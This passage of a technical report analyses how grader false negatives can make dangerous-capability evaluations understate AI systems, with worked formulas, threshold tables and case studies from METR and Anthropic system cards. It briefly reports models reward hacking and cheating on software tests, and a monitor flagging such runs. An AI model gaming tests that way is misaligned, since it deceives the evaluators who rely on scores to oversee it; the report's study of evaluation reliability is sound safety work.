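METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different version of the same test might have given a narrower range. It published newer capability evaluations in November,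 and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published that month, described those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Where the downward claim holds

The claim that grading errors understate capability is safest for tasks with a random flag that has not leaked. For these tasks, it holds at any success rate, including the very low rates that inability arguments depend on. It holds equally well for other graders once someone has checked every pass and removed the undeserved ones.

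For strict software tests and for LLM judges that follow a narrow reference, grading errors lower measured capability at moderate and high success rates. A system that scores 40% on such a test is probably more capable than its score suggests, but one that scores 3% may not be, and could be less capable. The break-even rates of 9% and 12% calculated above suggest where the effect might reverse, but a real evaluation would need error rates from its own grader.

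With a lenient judge, or a check that a system can satisfy by a shortcut, grading errors usually raise the measured capability of weak systems and may do the same for strong ones. Long written answers in biology are a likely example if the rubric is loose, because most of a weak system's attempts are wrong and the judge may pass some of them. These errors make an inability argument more cautious, because if an inflated score is below the threshold, the true rate is too.

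That reassurance applies only to claims about a success rate. Suppose a system succeeds in five of 100 attempts, and the grader has s = 0.8 and c = 0.98. On average, the grader will miss one of the five successes and wrongly pass about two of the 95 failures, so the measured rate will be slightly too high. But if the missed success was the only one on the hardest task in the set, the results will show that the system never solved that task.

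## How much grading error reverses a conclusion near a threshold

A grader can understate a system's capability without changing the conclusion about it. If the threshold is 50% and the system's graded score is 5%, the inability argument fails only if the grader missed at least nine in ten of the system's successes. If the graded score is 48%, missing one in 25 is enough.

### The reversal condition

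Solving the identity for the true rate gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend for LLM judges:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

If the grader never passes a failed attempt, c is 1 and this reduces to θ = p / s. An inability argument requires θ to be below T, so it fails once s falls to p / T. With a threshold of 50% and a score of 42%, that happens at a sensitivity of 0.84. At a sensitivity of 0.82, the true rate would be 51%, just above the threshold. But if the same grader also passes one failed attempt in twenty (c = 0.95), the true rate is 48% and the conclusion holds.

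With false positives included, the argument fails when

s ≤ (p − (1 − c)(1 − T)) / T

The table gives that critical sensitivity for several margins. Its last column gives the share of failing verdicts that would have to be wrong, assuming no false positives.

| Threshold (T) | Score (p) | Critical s, c = 1 | Critical s, c = 0.98 | Critical s, c = 0.95 | Wrong failing verdicts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
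| 50% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 3.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 13.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.02 | None | 8.2% |

A score five points below the threshold leaves much less room for grading error when the threshold is 50% than when it is 10%, because the error needed to reverse the conclusion depends on the ratio of score to threshold. Specificity also matters far more at the low threshold, where most attempts are real failures.

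Graders with sensitivities in this range are not unusual. With the error rates of the strict judge in the trivia study, a score of 42% implies a true rate of 50.7%.

The last column is the easiest to compare with an audit of failed attempts. The audit of computer-use benchmarks found that 10.7% of failing verdicts were false negatives, which would reverse a conclusion at a measured pass rate of 45% but not at 42%. At a threshold of 10%, a much smaller share is enough. If a system passes nine of 100 attempts, correcting one false negative among the 91 failures brings it to the threshold.

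A small number of grading errors can also erase the difference between two scores. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) examines differences between the arms of an interactive test of language models. Changing seven of 600 labels reduced one difference to zero, while two others required 21 and 50 changes.

### Extra margin for an uncertain grader

An evaluator can also leave the score alone and move the threshold. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for tests meant to certify that a model's failure rate is low, and the algebra is the same for a success rate:

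T′ = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)T

If s is 0.90 and c is 0.98, a true rate of 50% appears as a score of 46%. To show that the true rate is below 50%, the developer therefore has to show that the score is below 46%.

The developer can only estimate s and c, so Feng, Shen and colleagues lower the threshold further to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model below a chosen level. Suppose the estimates come from 50 real successes and 50 real failures, and the grader scores 1,000 independent attempts. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a system exactly at the threshold, the formula gives a limit of 41.4%. A score of 42% would be too high to support the inability argument, even though correcting it with the estimated error rates gives a true rate of only 45%.

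More than half of the variance in that example comes from uncertainty about the sensitivity, so even an unlimited number of extra attempts would raise the limit only to about 42.1%.

The correction also magnifies errors when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. With s at 0.5 and c at 0.98, each point of error in the observed score moves the estimated true rate by about two points. The correction can therefore show that a conclusion is unsafe without establishing the opposite. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction reduced one difference between arms from 11.3 points to 3.2, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7.

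### Scores of zero

When a grader marks every attempt as a failure, grading error still affects the uncertainty around the estimated success rate, even though dividing zero by the grader's sensitivity leaves the estimate at zero.

If a system fails 20 independent attempts and the grader is perfect, the 95% upper bound on the system's true success rate is 13.9%. At that rate, 20 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time (0.861²⁰). If the grader misses some successes but produces no false positives, it passes an attempt with probability sθ, where θ is the true success rate and s is the probability that the grader passes a successful attempt. The 13.9% bound then applies to sθ, so the upper bound on θ is 13.9% divided by s.

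| Sensitivity (s) | Upper bound on θ after 0 of 20 | Failures needed to put the bound below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.9% | 29 |
| 0.8 | 17.4% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 27.8% | 59 |
| 0.2 | 69.6% | 149 |
| 0.1 | No bound | 299 |

A developer who doesn't know the grader's sensitivity can't tell which row applies. If the sensitivity could be as low as 0.1, the 20 failing grades are compatible with a system that succeeds every time.

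Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found an extreme case in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate looked for faulty conversations, so a "positive" in their study is a defect, not a success. The gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the reported rate is zero, the correction gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. They conclude that a zero from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data.

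The gate did not trigger because the developers had never connected it to the quality scores from the LLM judge that reviewed the conversations. It reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the gate failed none of them. A capability test could miss successes in the same way if its checker reads only the final submission and the flag appears earlier in the transcript.

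The correction can also fail for very low scores above zero, because the formula gives a negative rate when p is below 1 − c. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a classifier with a specificity of 0.968 to estimate how often two reviewers make similar points. The researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier reports a share below 3.2%. This is reasonable because a share can't be negative, but if a developer does the same with a capability test score, the resulting zero isn't evidence that the system never succeeds.

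### When repeated attempts repeat the error

The bounds above assume that the grader's errors are independent across attempts. A fixed checker usually violates this assumption, because it applies the same rule to every attempt and a system often solves a task the same way each time.

Suppose a system always solves a certain task by the same route, and there is a one-in-five chance that the checker's author overlooked that route. If the checker made a fresh decision on each attempt, the probability of 20 wrong rejections in a row would be about one in 100 trillion. With a fixed rule, the probability is one in five, because the checker rejects either every attempt or none, so the 19 rejections after the first add no information.

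The checker can miss every success even when the system is less predictable. If the system solves the task in 30% of attempts, and nine in ten of its solutions use the overlooked route, the checker will pass only 3% of attempts on average. Twenty attempts will contain an average of six real successes, but there is a 54% chance that the checker will record none.

An average sensitivity can hide how missed successes are distributed across tasks. In a suite with s = 0.9, the checker might miss a tenth of the successes on every task, or every success on a tenth of the tasks. Both can have the same effect on the total score. In the second case, though, dividing the bound for a failed task by 0.9 is the wrong correction. The uncorrected bound is right for most tasks and worthless for the rest, and more runs won't show which tasks are affected.

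More attempts per task reduce the random variation in the system's performance, but to reduce the grading error, evaluators need more tasks or a second grader that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Testing another model helps less than it seems, because if the two models learned to solve problems in similar ways, a rule that rejects one model's solution will probably reject the other's.

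### Published rule-out thresholds

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives numerical thresholds for many of its tests. It distinguishes rule-out evaluations, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a capability, from rule-in evaluations, which look for evidence that the model has it. A model that crosses a rule-out threshold may still be below the dangerous level, but the test can no longer show this, so grading error would take away evidence of safety.

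| Test | Rule-out threshold | Claude Opus 4.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, two tasks | 50% (rule-in at 80%) | 84.5% and 91.2% |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 45 hard tasks | More than 50% | 21 tasks (46.7%) |
| Compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 69.37% |
| Virology uplift trial | More than 2 times the control group's score | 1.97 times |

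False negatives can't reverse anything in the first two rows, because the scores had already crossed the thresholds.

The hard SWE-bench tasks fit the formula best, because software tests grade each attempt as a pass or a fail. If there are no false positives, the conclusion that the model is below the threshold is wrong when s is 0.93 or lower. If just two of the 24 failing verdicts (8.3%) were wrong, the correct score would be 23 of 45, or 51.1%, which would reverse the conclusion.

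The available evidence doesn't settle whether they are. If overly strict tests are as common among Anthropic's 45 tasks as OpenAI's audit found in the full benchmark, four or five tasks have them. The effect on the score may be smaller than that, because Anthropic had selected tasks it considered valid and a model can pass a task despite a faulty test. The conclusion holds at the rate of wrongly rejected fixes that METR's reviewers found (3.7% of tasks) but not at the upper limit of 16%. It could tolerate more wrong rejections if the tests also passed some incorrect fixes, since the critical sensitivity drops to 0.88 at c = 0.95.

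The test measures progress towards a checkpoint at which Anthropic aims to have its "AI Safety Level 3" security in place or nearly so. Little depended on this result, because the company released the model under that standard anyway.

The uplift trial came even closer to its threshold of 2. Biology experts wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. The assisted group's average score was 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average of about 0.339. If the graders withheld the same proportion of deserved credit from both groups, correcting the scores would leave the ratio at 1.97. But if they failed to recognise some valid methods that only the model suggested, restoring one percentage point to the assisted group's average would bring the ratio to 2.

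Anthropic set a second warning line for the same trial, at fewer than 4.5 critical failures per plan out of a possible 18. The assisted group averaged 5.8, so its true average would be below the line only if graders had marked more than one sound step per plan, on average, as a critical failure. Anthropic calls both lines highly conservative and notes that written plans may correlate poorly with success in a laboratory.

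Some thresholds depend on a single success rather than a percentage score. One of the card's biology tests asks whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and also get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. A model reaches the threshold if it meets the criteria for at least one of ten pathogens. Every model managed one half of the task or the other, but none managed both. One success wrongly graded as a failure would reverse that finding, however accurate the grader was on average.

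A rule-out can rest on a comparison with another model instead of a numerical threshold. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, noting that it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A grading error that affects both models equally does not change their ranking. With no false positives, the ranking is wrong only if the ratio of the grader's sensitivities for the two models, lower-scoring to higher-scoring, is smaller than the ratio of their scores. If the models scored 40% and 50%, for example, the grader would have to be less than 0.8 times as sensitive to the lower-scoring model's correct solutions as to the other model's.

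A developer can also move the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The risk report acknowledges that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. This change in wording may affect the conclusion more than any plausible correction to a score. Neither wording gives a value of T, so the reversal condition can be applied to individual tests that inform the overall claim, but not to the claim itself.

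### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how several ways of handling doubtful grades affect one safety conclusion. METR considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to run independently of people. It concluded that the model was low-risk on both counts, and that further development over the next six months would also be low-risk if existing trends held.

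The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. To project future growth, METR simulated a range of plausible growth rates and starting points, allowed for OpenAI possibly having had similar models internally 60 days earlier, and took the 97.5th percentile. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most such projections to stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for catastrophic risk from either danger.

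METR then checked whether it could be badly underestimating the model. It read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that seemed to cause spurious failures. It also used a monitor to look for reward hacking, in which a model cheats to appear to succeed. The monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14, which METR's main estimate counts as failures.

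The last column below multiplies METR's worst case by the change in the model's horizon. METR did not make this calculation.

| Treatment | 50% time horizon | Ratio to main estimate | Worst case for April 2026, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m (95% interval 1h 15m to 5h 50m) | 1 | 13.4 hours |
| Seven tasks removed | 3h 28m | 1.28 | 17.2 hours |
| Reward hacks counted as successes | About 3h 48m | 1.41 | 18.9 hours |
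| Both | About 5h 15m (2h to 17.4h) | 1.94 | 26.1 hours |

The scaled projection passes 20 hours if the horizon is understated by a factor of at least about 1.5. Neither change alone is enough to pass that threshold, but the two together are. METR described the combined figure of 5 hours 15 minutes as still far from concerning, which is a fair description of the model it had tested, but the six-month projection was closer to the threshold.

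The conclusion may still have been right, because the two changes don't both correct false negatives. Counting a cheat as a success adds a false positive, and METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous. The seven tasks were mostly broken or ambiguous, and some assumed tools the agent didn't have, so a perfect grader might still have failed many of those runs. METR called the procedure "highly biased" because it looked for faults only in failed runs, which could only raise the estimate.

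The scaling is also a simplification that holds if the same factor applies to all the models behind the trend, because the growth rate then stays the same. Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, which gives this some support. METR took that as reassurance that it had not underestimated the new model relative to the old one. But the 20-hour line is fixed, so an error shared by every model doesn't cancel when evaluators compare a projection with it.

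A grader can shorten a measured time horizon by a factor of 1.5 while missing fewer than a third of the successes, because a time horizon is not a pass rate. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, which together show roughly how fast success declines as tasks get longer. On that curve, a model with a horizon 1.5 times as long would succeed about 58% of the time on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.86, which misses 14% of successes, would record that as 50%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a fairly ordinary rate of missed successes could account for the whole margin.

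As further evidence, METR gave the model and an earlier version two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. All ten attempts failed, five on each project. If the attempts were independent and there were no false positives, ten failures would rule out a 50% success rate unless the grader's sensitivity was below about 0.52. But the attempts covered only two projects, so they are weaker evidence about 20-hour tasks in general. METR also argued that agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks, which provides a margin that doesn't depend on the grader.

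It was less clear that the main task suite could have registered a model at the 20-hour line. To estimate the suite's range, METR imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had on that task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven tasks. METR thought lucky runs and possibly cheating had inflated these figures. It still intended them as a lower limit on what the suite could measure, but both are below 20 hours, so they don't show that the suite could measure that far.

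By June 2026, the treatment of doubtful runs had come to matter more than the margin. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of the old 20-hour threshold, depending on how METR counted cheating. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so a few disputed grades can change the estimate substantially.

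### Delay in detecting a crossing

When capability is growing, an understated measurement still crosses the threshold eventually, but late. If the time horizon doubles every D months and the evaluation understates it by a constant factor f, then

delay = D × log₂ f

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compares its result with two trends, one doubling every seven months over the longer record and a more recent one doubling every four months.

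| Understatement (f) | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 1.4 months (about six weeks) | 2.5 months |
| 1.5 | 2.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 1.94 | 3.8 months | 6.7 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay, because the measured value takes less time to reach the threshold after the true value crosses it. The error is no safer, though, since the system is just as far beyond the threshold when the evaluation detects the crossing. The actual delay can also be longer than the table shows, because evaluators learn of a crossing only when they test a model. An error that delays detection by six weeks might cause evaluators to miss one model above the threshold, or none, depending on when developers release their models.

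*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that might never detect that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. The danger scale runs from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and AI systems advance one unit per time step. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which reflects how well tests in that range reveal danger the system really poses. The estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected. The model allows no false positives, so the estimate is never too high.

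They compare two testing regimes, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The better regime detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 steps. The weaker one takes an average of 1.5 steps and misses the crossing altogether just under 10% of the time. If detection drops sharply above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for such dangerous systems, the weaker regime's chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%, compared with about 10% for the better regime.

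These numbers are illustrative, and a missing test lowers the detection rate just as a bad grader does. But the model also gives the effect of a grader alone. If a grader independently misses half of the detections, the detection rate halves everywhere, and the chance of missing the crossing becomes the square root of what it was, so a 40% chance becomes about 63%. If the misses are correlated, because the grader rejects the same kind of solution at every level, further tests of the same design may never detect the crossing.

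## Measuring and correcting a grader's false negatives

### Reviewing failed attempts

The most direct way to find false negatives is to have someone check attempts that the grader failed. To turn the result into a true success rate, evaluators also need to know how many of the passes were real, because

θ = p × (share of passes that are real) + (1 − p) × m

In the earlier example with 100 attempts, 19 of the 22 passes and six of the 78 failures were real successes. The formula gives 0.22 × 0.864 + 0.78 × 0.077, or 25%. An evaluator who reviewed only the failures would add the six missed successes to the 22 passes and get 28%, which is too high because it still includes the three false passes. METR's review of failed runs had the same upward bias, which is the cautious direction for an argument that a system is incapable.

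When p is close to zero, so is the first term, and the true rate is almost the same as m. Suppose a system passes one attempt in 200, and a review finds that 4% of the attempts graded as failures were really successes. The true rate is then between 4.0% and 4.5%, about eight to nine times the score.

If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen failures and finds no missed success, m is below x with 95% confidence as long as (1 − x)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Finding one or two missed successes raises the number of checks needed:

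| Missed successes found | Failures to review to show m is below 5% | Failures to review to show m is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers apply when the pool of failures is large. If there are only 78 failures, checking 41 and finding no misses is enough to rule out four or more misses among the 78.

The right row and column depend on the margin between the score and the threshold. If the score is 2% and the threshold is 10%, m would have to reach 8.2% to reverse the conclusion, and 36 clean checks rule that out, leaving aside chance variation in the attempts themselves. If the score is zero and the threshold is 1%, the evaluator needs all 299 clean checks.

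Reviewers tend to start with the failures that look suspicious. Reviewing these is a good way to find a broken checker, but it overestimates m because suspicious failures are more likely to be misses than the rest. A random sample of failures avoids this bias. It should cover many tasks, because a fixed checker's misses are often concentrated in a few of them.

### Correcting a score with labelled attempts

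Evaluators can also correct a score with the Rogan–Gladen formula given earlier, θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1), but they need values for s and c. Lee and colleagues estimate both by running the judge on attempts that humans have labelled as successes or failures, then apply the correction to the judge's pass rate on the full test.

The result has three sources of uncertainty, which are the limited number of test attempts (N), of labelled successes (n₁) and of labelled failures (n₀):

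variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose a judge passes 300 of 1,000 attempts. On the labelled attempts, it passes 80 of 100 real successes and two of 100 real failures, so s is 0.80 and c is 0.98. The corrected rate is 0.28 / 0.78, or 35.9%. If the evaluator treats s and c as exact, the 95% interval runs from 32.3% to 39.5%. Including the uncertainty in the labels widens it to 30.3% to 41.5%. With a threshold of 40%, the first interval supports the inability argument and the second does not. (Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments, which give 29.9% to 41.7%.)

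They also work out how to divide a fixed labelling budget. The interval is narrowest when the ratio of labelled failures to labelled successes is roughly

n₀ / n₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − c) / (1 − s))

In the example, the best split of 200 labels is 115 successes and 85 failures. If the same judge had passed only 5% of attempts, the best split would be about six failures for every success, because specificity matters more at low success rates.

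Even a few dozen real successes can be hard to find when a system rarely succeeds. At a true rate of 2%, humans would have to check about 5,000 attempts to collect 100. Evaluators may therefore use successes by people or another model instead. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows the proportion of successes in the labelled set to differ from that in the test. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues varied the labelled set's proportion from 25% to 75% while the test's stayed at 50%, and the estimate remained unbiased. But the judge has to recognise these successes at the same rate as those of the system under test.

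### Calibration borrowed from another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested what happens when that condition fails. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, answered multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The study then used the judge's error rates on Qwen to correct the scores of both models:

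| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.988 | 0.746 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.395 | 0.348 |
| Score from the judge | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's error rates | 57.7% | 24.4% |

Gemma was the more accurate model, but the judge recognised fewer of its correct answers. Gemma's uncorrected score was about 7 points too low, and the correction made it 52 points too low. The corrected score is (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) / (0.988 + 0.395 − 1) = 0.094 / 0.383, or about 24%.

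The paper derives the error to expect from borrowed rates. If Δs and Δc are the new model's sensitivity and specificity minus the old model's, and s and c are the old model's, then

error = [θΔs − (1 − θ)Δc] / (s + c − 1)

For Gemma this gives about −46 points, nearly all from the drop in sensitivity. The remaining 6 or so points come from chance variation in the labelled sample.

Using Gemma's own error rates didn't solve the problem. Its s and c add up to 1.094, so the formula divides by 0.094, and a one-point error in the judge's score moves the corrected rate by about 11 points. The 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. If s + c were 1, the judge would pass right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula could recover the true rate from its verdicts.

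This judge was unusually poor and had no reference answer to work from. Some of Gemma's correct answers may also have followed from bad reasoning, and the judge would have been right to reject those. The size of the error is therefore not typical, but its direction is dangerous for an inability argument. A developer who calibrates a judge on last year's model and applies the correction to a stronger model could get a figure that is too low but looks more rigorous than the raw score.

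The mismatch can also be hard to detect. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two models in s + c could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction made Gemma appear 8.9 points less accurate than Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when it was really 0.3 points more accurate. The paper recommends that evaluators publish s, c and their sum for each model, with intervals. It advises against sharing a calibration when the models clearly differ, but cautions that the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove sharing is safe.

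### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowed calibration by starting from human labels on the tested system's own attempts. Humans label a random sample, and the judge grades both the sample and the remaining attempts:

estimate = human success rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Suppose humans find that 35% of the sampled attempts succeeded. The judge passes 28% of the sample and 30% of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 35 + (30 − 28), or 37%. The judge's strictness cancels out because it lowers both pass rates. A refinement called PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the 35% that humans found.

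*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives variance formulas that allow a direct comparison. The table applies them to the judge from the worked example (s = 0.80, c = 0.98), with 200 randomly chosen labelled attempts and 1,000 others that only the judge grades:

| Method | 95% margin at a true rate of 36% | 95% margin at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.6 points | ±3.0 points |
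| Rogan–Gladen | ±5.9 points | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference (λ = 1) | ±4.9 points | ±2.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.4 points | ±2.3 points |

The figures in the last column are rough because 200 attempts would include only about ten successes. They still show that at a low success rate, the Rogan–Gladen correction can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for its corrected scores to be more precise than human labels alone.

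*Efficient Inference* also shows that, for pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ is equivalent in large samples to the review formula at the start of this section, which uses the share of real successes among passes and among failures. Evaluators who check random samples of both passes and failures are therefore already using their labels efficiently, without special software.

In the biology test, PPI++ estimated Gemma's accuracy at 80.7%, with an interval of 71.7% to 89.0% that contained the true value. It was less accurate when comparing the two models, estimating a gap of 14.9 points when the true gap was 4.8. The main disadvantage is that every new model needs its own human labels.

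### Bounds on the judge's error

When there are few labels, an estimate of s or c can be far off by chance. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, deal with this by limiting how bad or good the judge can be. Their method searches for the combination of true rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that best fits all the data, but considers only error rates inside set bounds. (In their paper a "positive" is a failure by the model, but the algebra is the same.)

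The bounds come from the human-labelled data. If the judge recognised 8 of 10 labelled successes, the method restricts s to between about 0.60 and 0.88. With 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 0.75 to 0.84. Using bounds means the method doesn't need exact error rates, but these are 75% intervals, and the estimate becomes biased if the true rates lie outside them. Shen and colleagues accept that risk in return for a less variable estimate. They report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that sets separate bounds for attempts on which the judge was more or less confident did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

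Mean squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, which doesn't suit an inability argument. A 75% interval also leaves about a one-in-eight chance that the sensitivity is below the lower bound. A developer could instead use wider bounds and report the highest true success rate they allow. If a judge passes 30% of attempts, has a sensitivity between 0.60 and 0.88, and produces no false positives, that rate is 50%.

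### A regression model of the grader

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model from the UK AI Security Institute to explain why a judge disagrees with human graders, which none of the previous methods does. According to the institute's *LLM judges on trial*, evaluators can use the model to measure a system's performance and check the judge in the same analysis.

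The data are the scores that humans and LLM judges gave to a set of answers. For each score, the regression takes in who graded the answer, which system wrote it, which question it answered and, if needed, how long it was. A simple version looks like this:

underlying score = average + grader effect + system effect + question effect + (grader × question) effect

The model then converts the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10, or into the probability of a pass. It returns a range of plausible values for each effect. A negative grader effect for the judge means it marks more strictly than the other graders do on average. A term for each combination of grader and system shows whether the judge is especially strict with one system, which is a direct check on borrowed calibration. A term for each combination of grader and question can reveal a reference answer that is too narrow.

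In one example, human and LLM graders agreed less than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was below zero). The regression showed that the humans consistently gave higher scores but that the graders hardly differed in how they treated particular questions. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions, agreement rose substantially. Most of the disagreement therefore came from a constant difference in strictness, which an evaluator can correct, rather than random noise. The paper uses only simulated data, so this shows what the method can detect but not how real graders behave.

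With pass-or-fail grades, the grader effect measures only the net difference in strictness. A judge that wrongly fails ten attempts and wrongly passes ten others could have an effect near zero. Evaluators would still need a table of all four grading outcomes to find the judge's sensitivity.

### Layered graders and agent-assisted audits

Sometimes evaluators can remove most false negatives before they need any statistical correction. *Grading the Grader* tested this on LAMBDA, an AI agent for data analysis, using 153 tasks that each had a single number as the answer. A fixed checker looked for a number within 2% of the reference. If it found none, an LLM judge read the agent's full output, picked out the intended answer and allowed a 3% difference. A person then checked the full record of every task and found 72 real successes. Neither grader passed any of the 81 real failures, but they differed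 widely in how many successes they recognised:

| Grader | Real successes recognised, out of 72 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checker that reads the last number in the output | 19 | 26% |
| Fixed checker that first looks for the part of the output that answers the question | 62 | 86% |
| Improved fixed checker followed by the LLM judge | 70 | 97% |

Most of the improvement came from finding the answer in the output. In one task, the agent correctly reported 0.61. The LLM judge found that number, but the improved fixed checker picked up the number 2 from a command that rounded the result to two decimal places.

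The paper reports a false negative rate of 1.3%, which is two misses among all 153 tasks. Those two misses are 2.8% of real successes and 2.4% of failing verdicts. All three rates are small, but with only 72 successes, the true miss rate among successes could be as high as 8.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The result also depends on a follow-up message that asked the agent for a single number when its answer was missing or unclear. Without this message, the two graders together recognised only 35% of the successes. Some of the improvement came from better elicitation, because many of the first outputs contained no clear answer to grade.

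The person who checked the tasks also judged them from excerpts of up to 100 characters, and these quick judgements matched the final label in 136 of the 153 cases. They were more reliable for confirming failures than successes. A quick pass can reduce the work, as long as someone reads the full record in doubtful cases.

AI agents can do the first pass on longer attempts, much as they helped screen tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. This kind of audit can miss grading errors that the first pass doesn't flag, so evaluators also need to review a sample of the attempts it clears.

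Suppose a grader fails 1,000 attempts, an agent flags 100 of them as possible successes, and humans confirm 40. If the evaluators stop there, they will report that m is 4%. If humans also check 59 random attempts from the 900 that the agent cleared and find no successes, the 900 could still contain about 45, and m could be as high as 8.5%. The evaluators can narrow that range only by having humans check more of the cleared attempts.

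### Successes that experts also miss

Every method above treats the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and prediction-powered inference is designed to estimate the average human label. The assumption is reasonable when the reviewer only has to find a number in a transcript, but much less so when a system solves a biology or cyber problem in a way the expert has never seen.

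Suppose 25 of 100 attempts really succeed, but five of those successes use a method that both the judge and the experts wrongly reject. The judge passes 16 of the other 20 successes and no failures. The experts record 20 successes, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 16 out of 20, or 80%, when it is really 16 out of 25, or 64%. The correction raises the score from 16% to 20%, still 5 points below the true rate of 25%. More labels from the same experts would only narrow the interval around 20%.

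A person checking grades can also adopt the answer key's assumptions. In one *Grading the Grader* task, the agent calculated a one-sided p-value of 0.006, but the reference answer was the two-sided value, 0.012. The human annotator followed the reference and marked this as a failure. The paper calls the result an error in one place and a possibly defensible choice in another. The study had only one annotator, who could see the automatic grades during the quick check.

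Reviewers who don't see the reference answer or the grader's verdict are less likely to repeat the grader's mistakes, but they can still miss the same correct solutions. Trying the solution is more reliable. A reviewer can run an exploit against a practice target and see whether it gains access, even if they don't understand the method at first. Nobody should try out a written plan to make a dangerous pathogen, so expert opinion is usually the best label available for those plans.

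## What safety cases and evaluation reports say about grader error

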